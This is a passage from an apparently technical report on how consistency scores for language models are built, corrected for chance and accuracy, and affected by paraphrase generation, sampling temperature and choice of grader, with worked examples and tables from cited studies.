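Computer 1 is the fastest by the arithmetic mean, ties for last by the geometric mean and is the slowest by the harmonic mean. Smith could say which mean is right because a user who has to run both programs cares about the total time, and only the harmonic mean agrees with it. The early consistency scores have no such total, because adding a negation gap to the square root of a difference between products doesn't give a meaningful quantity.

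The geometric mean still has defenders where results are ratios. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, divides each model's error by the error of a simple baseline. With the geometric mean, half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another cancel out, and the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking. The arbitrary units of consistency scores wouldn't affect the ranking either, since doubling every negation score would change all models' geometric means by the same factor. The square root in the Bayes' rule score would still affect it. A single zero also makes the whole mean zero, so a model with scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 gets the same result as a model that never contradicts itself. *fev-bench* avoids such extremes by treating any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01, but if a tester did this with consistency scores, the result would depend on the cut-off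 they chose.

Even within one check, the choice of formula can change which model has the lower average. Suppose one model has negation gaps of 0.10 and 0.10 and another has gaps of 0 and 0.18. The second has the lower mean gap, 0.09 against 0.10. If the tester squares the gaps before averaging, the first model has the lower mean, 0.010 against 0.016. Both formulas rank individual violations in the same order and are zero only when there is no violation.

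Researchers who evaluate search engines have debated this problem. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) uses a standard from measurement theory, which counts a statement as meaningful only if it stays true on every equally valid version of a scale. If the gap and its square are equally valid, the claim that the second model is more consistent on average fails this standard. The paper proposes converting search scores into evenly spaced ranks so that each step counts the same. Moffat disagrees in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022), arguing that the usual search scores are well founded because each represents how useful a list of results is to a user. On this view, even spacing would make the scores less meaningful. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) replies that Moffat misses the concept of meaningfulness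 altogether.

Neither side's argument justifies averaging the early consistency scores. Moffat's defence works for a score that represents something, such as usefulness. One could defend the negation gap this way by arguing that a gap of 0.2 harms a user twice as much as a gap of 0.1. Fluri and colleagues didn't argue this, and a similar argument would be difficult to make for the monotonicity score, which ignores the size of a reversal.

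### Ranks, votes and fitted scales

One way to compare two sets of results without a common scale is to count the checks on which each scores better. GPT-4 does better with the original prompt than with the negation prompt on two checks and worse on one. However, this method gives a tiny difference the same weight as a huge one.

Votes can also contradict each other. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated accuracy, response time and answer length as three voters on a set of logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, so there was no overall winner. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. Averaging each model's ranks prevents cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of the others. When they added Llama-2 to one comparison, Claude 3 Opus fell from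 third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of these three models' results had changed. Such reversals were possible in 44 subjects.

These problems don't always arise. Voting gives a proper ranking if, for instance, the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested.

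Ignoring the size of the scores sometimes makes a leaderboard harder to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on for the model to rank first. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks, the median was 13 tasks if the ranking used the arithmetic mean, 22 if it used the share of comparisons that a model wins, and 12 if a majority of the tasks decided between each pair of models. A developer could presumably exploit an average of consistency checks in the same way, by training a model to make large gains on a few of them.

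Another option is to estimate a common scale from the results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because each benchmark has its own D and α, the method allows a score of 60% to reflect different capabilities on different benchmarks.

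The method Ho and colleagues used needs a lot of overlapping data. They used 1,324 scores and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, whereas Fluri and colleagues ran their forecasting checks on two models. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true but find that it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Using the method for consistency checks would require separate evidence for that assumption, since GPT-4's scores on different checks moved in opposite directions when the prompt changed.

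### Reporting the scores side by side

Nobody has to combine the scores. Fluri and colleagues reported each check separately, and their table shows more clearly than any average that the negation prompt helped with negation but not with the other rules. Smith notes that many computer engineers likewise argued that only a series of numbers can describe performance accurately. Smith answered that people will use single numbers anyway, so it is important to choose the best one.

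Separate scores are enough to rank two models when one does at least as well as the other on every check. GPT-4 had lower (better) mean scores than GPT-3.5-turbo on all four forecasting checks, so it ranks ahead under any positive weights. For GPT-4, the original prompt likewise beats the paraphrase prompt, with two lower scores and a tie. But comparing the negation prompt with either of the other two requires a decision about weights. A tester can report which weights would favour each option, such as the 47% for negation above, and leave the choice to readers. Someone who plans to use a model for "what if" forecasts, for example, has a reason to give Bayes' rule more weight.

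Scores from different checks are still hard to compare when they are reported side by side instead of averaged. Readers who see 10.9% and 58.8% listed under the same threshold may conclude that the model is about five times worse at Bayes' rule. Side-by-side scores also don't help a developer choose among several versions of a model when each is best on a different check. The developer has to decide how much of one kind of violation to accept in exchange for less of another, and the early scores don't show how to weigh the two.

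## How chance, accuracy and constant answers raise a consistency score

Two checks can report the same kind of figure, such as the share of tuples that pass, while one has a rule that is much easier to satisfy. A model can also score high by answering accurately or by always giving the same answer.

### How often random answers satisfy a rule

Suppose a model labels each statement true or false at random, with equal probability. A transitivity check might use the statements "a golden retriever is a dog", "every dog is a mammal" and "a golden retriever is a mammal". Of the eight possible combinations of answers, only "true, true, false" breaks the rule, so the model satisfies transitivity 87.5% of the time by chance. An implication between two statements fails in one combination out of four, so the model satisfies it 75% of the time. A statement and its negation are related by an exclusive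 "or", which means exactly one of them must be true, and the model satisfies this 50% of the time.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson and colleagues correct for these chance levels with the formula

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 0 means that the model does no better than the coin, and 1 means that it always satisfies the rule. The same 90% satisfaction looks very different after the correction:

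| Rule | Satisfied by chance | Corrected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 87.5% | 0.2 |
| Implication | 75% | 0.6 |
| Negation | 50% | 0.8 |

A model that satisfies each rule 90% of the time breaks it 10% of the time. Coin-flip answers break transitivity 12.5% of the time and the negation rule 50% of the time, so the model breaks transitivity 80% as often as chance and the negation rule only 20% as often.

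The correction also magnifies noise. With 500 tuples, an observed rate of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The correction multiplies this by eight for transitivity, giving 0.11, and by two for negation, giving 0.03 (own calculation). A corrected transitivity score of 0.2 is therefore barely distinguishable from 0.

### The ProbCT tests

Richardson and colleagues tested their scoring method, ModelLog, on five sets of tests called ProbCT. They used 12 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families that had been trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The statements in the tests come from a database of word meanings and a database of facts. A language model removed faulty examples. Two annotators then checked samples of the remaining examples, and each judged at least 88% of them correct on every test.

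The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "Satsuma is a type of", and the researchers record the probability that the next word is "fruit". A sensible word can have a low probability just because many others would also fit, so the researchers multiply its odds by an estimate of how many words are plausible there. With about 50 plausible words, a probability of 2% becomes about 50%. They interpret the result as the probability that the model accepts the statement.

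To score a rule, they treat the statements as independent and add up the probabilities of all the true-or-false combinations that satisfy it. For "if A, then B" this gives

1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B)).

The percentages below are the share of examples on which this figure is higher than chance, not the share on which the model satisfies the rule. The last two columns cover pairs of statements that cannot both be true, such as a golden retriever being a mammal and a reptile, or Paris being in France and in Germany.

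| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
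| Qwen3-14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

The transitivity result fell from 81.0% for the smallest Gemma model to 40.4% for the largest, while the negation result stayed near 19%. Testing only transitivity would favor the smallest model by a wide margin, but testing only exclusive locations would favor the largest.

The small models probably don't reason better. One implication example uses *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea, and requires a model that calls it a flea to call it an insect too. The smallest Gemma gave "flea" a probability of 7% and "insect" 78%, while the largest gave "flea" 83% and "insect" 3%. The largest model favored the more precise word, but its corrected score was −2.21, compared with 0.94 for the smallest. Across all the implication examples, the average probability of the specific word rose from 53% in the smallest model to 70% in the largest, while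 that of the broader word fell from 70% to 45%. The smallest model often satisfied the rule because it gave the "if" part a low probability, which is also why global violation rates are lower than conditional ones.

The researchers also ran a version in which the model had to accept all the true statements in an example. The decline with size then disappeared for Qwen and for Gemma, whose transitivity result was 40.8% for the smallest model and 45.1% for the largest. Llama's result still fell, from 64.5% to 51.3%. This version requires knowing which statements are true, which consistency checks are supposed to make unnecessary.

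The tests cover models with at most 14 billion parameters and require each answer to be a single token, the unit of text a model predicts. The results depend on how the researchers rescale the probabilities. On exclusive locations, Gemma-3-12B scored 23.8% with their usual method, but 44.4% and 59.4% with two alternatives. The declines on transitivity and implication appeared with all three methods.

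The chance level also assumes that every statement is equally likely to be true or false. A model that gave every statement a probability of 10% would beat chance on all the transitivity and implication examples and on none of the negation examples (own calculation). Even a model whose probabilities were spread at random between 0 and 1 would beat chance on about 66% of transitivity examples, 60% of implications and 50% of negations. So although the researchers corrected each example for chance, the shares in the table still don't have a common baseline.

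The negation score also penalises uncertainty. A model that gives 50% to both a statement and its negation has coherent probabilities, and it would get a perfect score on the 2023 negation check for forecasts. Under ModelLog, its probability of accepting exactly one of them is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its corrected score is 0. Even answers of 70% and 30% get only 0.16. This penalty makes sense for testing whether a model commits to one side, but not for scoring forecasts, where 50% may be the best answer.

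### Models that usually give the same answer

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) applied the same correction to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each of its 12 tests, a model produces something with a certain property and then judges whether the result has it. Raw agreement rates are not directly comparable across tests, so the paper set chance at 1/2 for yes-or-no judgements and at 1/K for a choice among K options. Averaged over the models, the corrected score was 0.89 when a model had to recognise its own example of a concept. It was −0.08 when a model had to recognise that an explanation was incomplete after deliberately leaving something out of it.

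In ten of these tests, the consistent judgement is always "yes". A model that says yes to everything would therefore score 1 on all ten, before and after the correction. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this tendency from real consistency needs more work. The generator-validator check from 2023 avoided the problem by sometimes asking for incorrect answers, which the model then had to reject.

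Another option is to calculate the chance level from the model's own answers, as statisticians do with a family of measures called kappa. If a model says yes 90% of the time, two unrelated answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Suppose its answers to two wordings of each question agree 91% of the time. The corrected score is 0.82 if chance is set at 50%, but only 0.5 if chance is set at 82%.

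*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) uses a version of kappa to compare a model's answers in different languages, because simple matching would give 100% to a model that always picks the same option. It also counts each invalid reply as an answer that matches no other, since discarding them would raise the score.

Kappa's correction for chance does not separate accuracy from habit. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, a model that answers them all correctly has the same high chance agreement as one that says yes equally often out of habit. If a model always says yes, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. The tester learns that the test is uninformative but gets no score.

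### Why accurate models look consistent

A model that is nearly always right will nearly always give consistent answers. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked out how strong this effect is. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems that each have two possible answers. In one problem, a woman is bowling, and the model has to say whether learning that the ball fell into the gutter makes it more or less likely that she is getting a strike.

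They define paraphrastic consistency, P_C, as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem either both right or both wrong. Let θ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right. Two paraphrases drawn at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over all problems gives

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²].

The average of θ is the model's overall accuracy A, and the average of θ² is A² plus the variance of θ. Therefore

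P_C = A² + (1 − A)² + 2 Var(θ).

A variance cannot be negative, so P_C cannot fall below A² + (1 − A)². It reaches this minimum when the model has the same chance of success on every problem and the wording alone determines whether it succeeds. For an accuracy of 80%, the minimum is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A 95% accurate model scores at least 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, even if all its errors come from the wording.

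The exact minimum score depends on how the tester pairs the answers. If there are only two fixed wordings, a model that is 80% accurate on each could give matching answers on as few as 60% of the problems, because all its errors could fall on different problems. At 95% accuracy, the minimum is 90%. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the same limit for two separate models, whose answers cannot differ often if both are very accurate.

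To take accuracy into account, Srikanth and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in correctness comes from the wording. Each answer is right or wrong, so the total variance is A(1 − A). The average variance within a problem is (1 − P_C)/2. Dividing the second by the first gives

share due to paraphrasing = (1 − P_C) / [2A(1 − A)].

The table applies this formula to their results on problems based on photo captions. The last two columns were calculated for this report. The accuracy and consistency figures include their adjustment for deliberately choosing a mix of easy and hard problems.

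| Model | Accuracy | P_C | Floor | Share due to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 0.901 | 0.739 | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 0.841 | 0.686 | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 0.880 | 0.500 | 24% |

RoBERTa has the highest P_C, but Curie has the lowest share due to paraphrasing, so the correction ranks Curie above RoBERTa. Curie's answers were stable, but they had little to do with the problems, since its accuracy was close to chance.

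Two simpler models reached a P_C of 100% on another set of problems with accuracies of about 52%, presumably because they always chose the same option. Their share due to paraphrasing was 0%, the best possible result. Srikanth and colleagues also found that RoBERTa models trained on 5% or less of the examples were highly consistent because they gave the same answer to every problem. With more examples, the models learned to tell the problems apart and became less consistent.

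Subtracting the share due to paraphrasing from 1 gives (P_C − floor) / (1 − floor), which is the earlier correction with the floor in place of the chance level. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that several common measures of agreement between models, including kappa, have the same form. These measures differ in what they count as chance.

The choice matters because each correction catches a different fault. Suppose that a tester asks yes-or-no questions in two wordings, and that the right answer is "yes" for half of them. The corrected scores for five imaginary models would be (own calculation):

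| How the model answers | Raw agreement | Chance set at 50% | Chance from its own answers | Chance from its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says yes 90% of the time, at random | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Always says yes | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Is right 95% of the time, with random slips | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

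The 95% accurate model gets 0 in the last column, like the coin, because that column measures how far a model's errors depend on the question instead of the wording, and this model's errors don't depend on the question at all. A user would still see far fewer contradictions from it than from the coin. Raw agreement is therefore the better figure for judging how often answers will change. The accuracy correction is more useful for working out why a model fails, but it requires an answer key.

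### Errors that stay the same

The last model makes the same mistakes every time, and no correction in the table lowers its score. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) looked for such mistakes in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions from each of four finance question sets, three of them from professional exams. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as rewording them, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, with three variants each. This produced 23,170 observations, each with a consistency score from 0 to 1 based on entropy.

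The models were wrong in 2,014 cases, and in 1,213 of these (60%) the consistency score was at least 0.8. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so raising the threshold leaves most of them in. Consistent errors made up 7.2% of all observations with a threshold of 0.5, and still 5.05% when perfect consistency was required.

Almost 90% of all the observations had a consistency score of at least 0.8. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would also have scored that high, but only 60% did. The error rate was 5.8% among the consistent answers and 33.7% among the others, so keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the overall error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, or by about a third. Consistency does help to identify errors, but this filter would still miss most of them.

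Asking a second model doesn't remove these errors either. Both models were wrong on 282 of their 4,264 shared items, while Zhang and colleagues calculate that independent errors would have coincided about 45 times. Some of this overlap is expected because hard questions are hard for both models, but whatever its cause, it makes agreement between models a weaker sign of correctness.

### Constant and dogmatic forecasters

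A forecaster can also pass many checks on stated probabilities without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies three of their ten rules: negation, paraphrase, and a rule that an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities if some other event does or doesn't happen, weighted by how likely each case is. By their formulas, it satisfies four more. For example, one rule says that an event cannot be more likely than its consequence, which holds when both are given 50%.

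It fails the other three:

- P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(A and B), but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.
- The same rule for three events requires 0.125 to equal 0.5.
- P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B and not A), but 0.5 is not 1.

Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster needs a consistent picture of the world to pass a variety of checks. But using more checks doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects such a picture. A forecaster that answers 0% to everything satisfies nine of the ten rules, failing only negation (own calculation). In a simple average of pass rates, it would score 90%, and the forecaster that always answers 50% would score 70%. A single well-chosen check exposes each of them, but averaging makes the failure harder to see.

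A dogmatic forecaster is harder to detect. It picks one possible future, specified in full detail, and gives 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. Its answers satisfy all ten rules, because the rules hold in every possible future. They are also coherent in Predd and colleagues' sense, because they match a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one future.

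No one can make a Dutch book against such a forecaster either, because its bets break even if the future it predicts comes true. A forecaster that is certain of a Democratic victory would pay a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if the Democrats win. It breaks even if they win and loses the dollar if they don't.

Passing all ten rules in this way takes some ability, because the forecaster has to keep its answers consistent with one imagined future across many questions, but it takes no knowledge of the real future. Suppose the questions are about fair coin flips. The dogmatic forecaster is right about half the time, so its average Brier score is 0.5. Answering 50% every time halves that to 0.25, which is better, but breaks three of the rules when the questions combine several flips. A third forecaster could give each flip 50% and calculate every combination correctly, such as 25% for two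 heads. It would pass all ten rules and have the best possible Brier score for coin flips. It would still pass every rule if it treated elections and wars as coin flips too.

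## How studies differ in their questions, sampling and grading

Papers that report a model's "consistency" don't all measure the same thing. Novikova and colleagues found in their review that some researchers define the term to suit their own task, some define it very broadly and some don't define it at all. Some of the definitions contradict each other. Besides logical rules and paraphrases, the review covers "moral consistency", which means keeping the same moral values in different situations, and "informational consistency", a term that one paper uses without explaining it. About a third of the studies used custom tasks instead of standard ones. Some researchers described how they built their test set but didn't release it, and most used only automatic scores, with no human ratings.

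Benchmarks on other subjects have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 348 papers defined what they were testing and 99 did not. It classes the definition as contested in 225 cases and widely agreed in 203. A common response is to propose a new measure. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey that found no comprehensive consistency benchmark, and offers six new metrics to fill the gap.

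### Three meanings of "consistent"

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Tang asked each model every question several times and counted the model as consistent on a question only if every answer was right. This consistency score can never exceed accuracy, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer every time is counted as inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest accuracy, 80.3%, and a consistency of 74.0%.

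That 74.0% also depends on the number of runs. The paper describes ten runs per question but reports 300 responses per model for the 100 questions, or three runs each. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right in all three runs, but only a 35% chance of getting it right in all ten.

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, compared answers across languages. They collected questions of local interest in 31 languages and had people translate the non-English ones into English. Their consistency score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both languages, out of those it answers correctly in at least one. They left out questions that the model got wrong in both, because including them would have required judging whether two wrong answers in different languages mean the same thing. The best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama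 3.1 405B, scored 0.46.

This score also rises with accuracy. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, a model with 30% accuracy in both would score 0.18, and one with 90% accuracy would score 0.82 (own calculation). The two best models answered about a third of the questions correctly, so 0.46 is well above what independence would give.

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) measured consistency as the share of answer pairs that agree, whether right or wrong, much like ParaRel's pairwise agreement. They say that if two models are about equally accurate, the one that keeps making the same mistakes is arguably preferable. Tang's measure gives no credit for repeated mistakes, and Hupkes and Bogoychev's ignores them.

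The three definitions can rank the same two models differently. Suppose each model answers ten questions twice:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 4 | 5 |
| Right once | 2 | 5 |
| Same wrong answer twice | 3 | 0 |
| Two different wrong answers | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency as defined by Tang | 40% | 50% |
| Consistency as defined by Hupkes and Bogoychev | 67% | 50% |
| Consistency as defined by Nalbandyan and colleagues | 70% | 50% |

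### Generated questions that change the meaning

Language models now write many of the test questions, and if a generated question has the wrong meaning, the check counts the error as an inconsistency in the tested model. Suppose the original question is "Will the company release its new phone in March?" and the generated negation is "Will the company release its new phone after March?" The phone could also come out in February, or never, so a forecaster can answer 50% and 30% without contradiction. A negation check would still report a gap of 0.2.

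Faghih and colleagues object that earlier studies often used paraphrases without rigorously checking their meaning. In their own study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, made one of the two automatic checks for equal meaning, and was one of the models tested. For the other check, a separate classifier had to find that each version implied the other. Human reviewers disagreed with 2% to 8% of the verdicts, so some flawed paraphrases probably remained.

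A few flawed paraphrases matter most for strict measures, such as one used by Faghih and colleagues that counts every set of paraphrases in which any two answers get different labels. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning, about 40% of sets of ten would contain at least one of them, but only about 10% of pairs would (own calculation). On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 had conflicting labels in 39.8% of sets, but its accuracy by majority vote was only 2.3 percentage points below its accuracy on the original wording.

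Researchers also disagree about what makes a rewording valid. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if it preserves the correct answer and the information needed to answer the question. A model judge rated 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled further samples of the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. The paper reports that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information. This figure isn't comparable with the 92% to 98% from Faghih and colleagues, whose reviewers decided whether two questions ask exactly the same thing. For example, "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Which English playwright wrote *Hamlet*?" have the same answer, but the second gives a hint.

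Human reviewers are not always a reliable standard. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators assessed paraphrases that changed the grammatical voice, for instance from active to passive. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.51 for ChatGPT's paraphrases and 0.33 for DeepSeek's.

A valid paraphrase may still be easier than the original question. Romanou and colleagues measured how far the worst variant of each type lowered a model's accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, word-level changes such as typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, but paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered it by only 0.4. They suggest that the model may be more robust to paraphrasing, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If the second explanation is right, tests with generated paraphrases understate how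 much answers would vary between real users. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7 points on the same paraphrases, so any such simplification did not protect every model from a larger drop.

### Resampling and rewording

Some researchers send one prompt several times and compare the answers. How often the answers agree depends on the temperature, even when the model's underlying probabilities are the same. Sampling at temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, two samples agree 58% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 74% of the time at 0.5 (own calculation). At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so the samples always agree.

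Rewording a question at temperature 0 tests whether the model's favourite answer changes. A model with a slight preference for one answer can repeat it every time under one wording and switch under another. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options. They tested nine open models from 2024, first with five runs of one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, then with ten different prompts, and then with the options in different orders. The percentages are shares of answer pairs that agree:

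| Model | Same prompt, five runs | Ten prompts | Reordered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | 92.5% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 86.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 54.4% | 47.9% | 59.6% |

Qwen-2 7B ranked first of the nine models for consistency when the prompt stayed the same, but seventh when the prompt changed. Accuracy can't explain its consistency on the unchanged prompt, since the model answered only about 45% of the questions correctly. A study that tested consistency only by resampling the same prompt would have picked one of the models most sensitive to prompt changes.

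The ten prompts all word the question the same way. They differ in where the question appears and in their instructions, some of which include reasoning step by step. Faghih and colleagues reword the question, which is a different test, though people might call both "prompt sensitivity".

Scores also depend on which prompts a study includes. One of the ten prompts told the model to reply with only a single letter, and it lowered every model's accuracy. Mistral Large scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro with this prompt and at least 59.2% in all the other tests. Nalbandyan and colleagues left the prompt out of most of their analysis to avoid exaggerating the effect. This is defensible, but a user who wants one-letter answers would get the lower accuracy.

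They also give each model an overall consistency rate, which they describe as an average across the experiments. For Qwen-2 7B it is 57.5%, although the plain average of the three rates in the table is 69.2%. They may also have compared answers between experiments, but the description doesn't make this clear.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, compared how much models' responses vary when a prompt is resampled and when it is reworded. They asked models to advise a president during a naval crisis and scored how much 20 responses differed from one another. Inconsistency rose steadily with temperature in the four OpenAI models they tested this way. They also wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran each once at temperature 0. For three of the models, these responses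 differed about as much as responses to a single prompt resampled at temperature 0.2, while for GPT-4 they differed less. Whether wording or chance appears to be the larger source of inconsistency therefore depends on the temperature used for resampling. No temperature is standard, and some researchers leave each model at its default.

The results of many rewording tests also include sampling noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance, and they treat their figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. Repeating each question in the same words, as Fluri and colleagues did in 2023, shows how much of the variation is due to chance.

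Question difficulty also affects resampling scores. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that 85% of predictions on the easiest level of mathematics problems were identical across the five runs, compared with 29.6% on the hardest. A model can therefore look more consistent in one study than in another because the questions were easier.

### Grading the same answers differently

Suppose a model answers "fifty years" to one version of a question and "50 years" to another. A person would say the answers agree, but exact matching counts them as different, and a word-overlap score gives 0.5 because one of the two words matches. If a third answer is "fifty years, until the treaty", it implies the first answer but isn't implied by it. An entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, counts these two answers as consistent if one direction is enough, but not if both are required.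 A judge model told to ignore explanations would probably count them as consistent.

Inconsistency scores based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as lists of numbers, can also be above 0 when two answers mean the same thing. Shrivastava and colleagues measure inconsistency by subtracting BERTScore, an embedding-based similarity score, from 1. They tested this measure on pairs of texts with known differences. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08 and rearranging sentences gave 0.17, although neither was supposed to change the meaning. Changing the meaning while keeping most of the words gave 0.37. They therefore took 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. Because answers with the same meaning rarely score exactly 0, the measure does not meet the requirement of Paleka and colleagues that a violation score be zero if and only if the rule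 holds. The 0.17 that is typical of a harmless rearrangement here would be a large gap on the 2023 negation check.

### Experiments that change only the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format. They graded the responses once with traditional rules and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each response with the correct answer.

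The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the traditional method, the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time:

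| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity found in earlier work is an artefact of the evaluation. However, their multiple-choice comparison changes how answers are elicited as well as how they are graded. The traditional method takes the option the model gives the highest probability, while the judge grades an answer the model has written. On MATH, a set of competition problems, both methods graded written answers. The traditional rules recognised equivalent formulas, and the average correlation was 0.96 with either method. This suggests that good rules can work as well as a judge, at least where answers have a standard form.

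Hua and colleagues also had three students grade a sample of answers by hand. The sample covered 50 questions per benchmark, with one model's answers under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues see as evidence that templates have little effect. On the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template, even with human graders. That share was 48% for GPQA Diamond, which has very difficult science questions. Gemma-2's ARC-Challenge answers changed between right and wrong on 14% of the sampled questions, although its accuracy on the full benchmark hardly varied. Better grading removed most of the variation in accuracy, but a check on individual answers would still find many inconsistencies.

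When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as judge of the ARC-Challenge answers, most standard deviations barely changed. The exception was Gemini's own answers, whose standard deviation was 2.0 percentage points with Gemini as judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini.

An updated judge can change the results more. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) reran tests of how well models respond to people seeking mental health support. The original judge models for one test were no longer available, so the researchers gave the same responses to newer judges from the same companies. Both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower marks than their predecessors, especially for empathy and active listening. Safety marks changed less. The marks measured quality rather than consistency, but a consistency score that depends on a judge's verdict has the same weakness.

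### How closely automatic scores follow people's judgements

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, argue that human judgement should be the standard for whether two answers mean the same thing. They divided 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts from users of a chatbot site among three small open models. Each prompt received ten responses, which gave 45 pairs per prompt and 4,500 in all, or 2,938 after removing duplicates. Then 2,976 people each rated the similarity of five pairs on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

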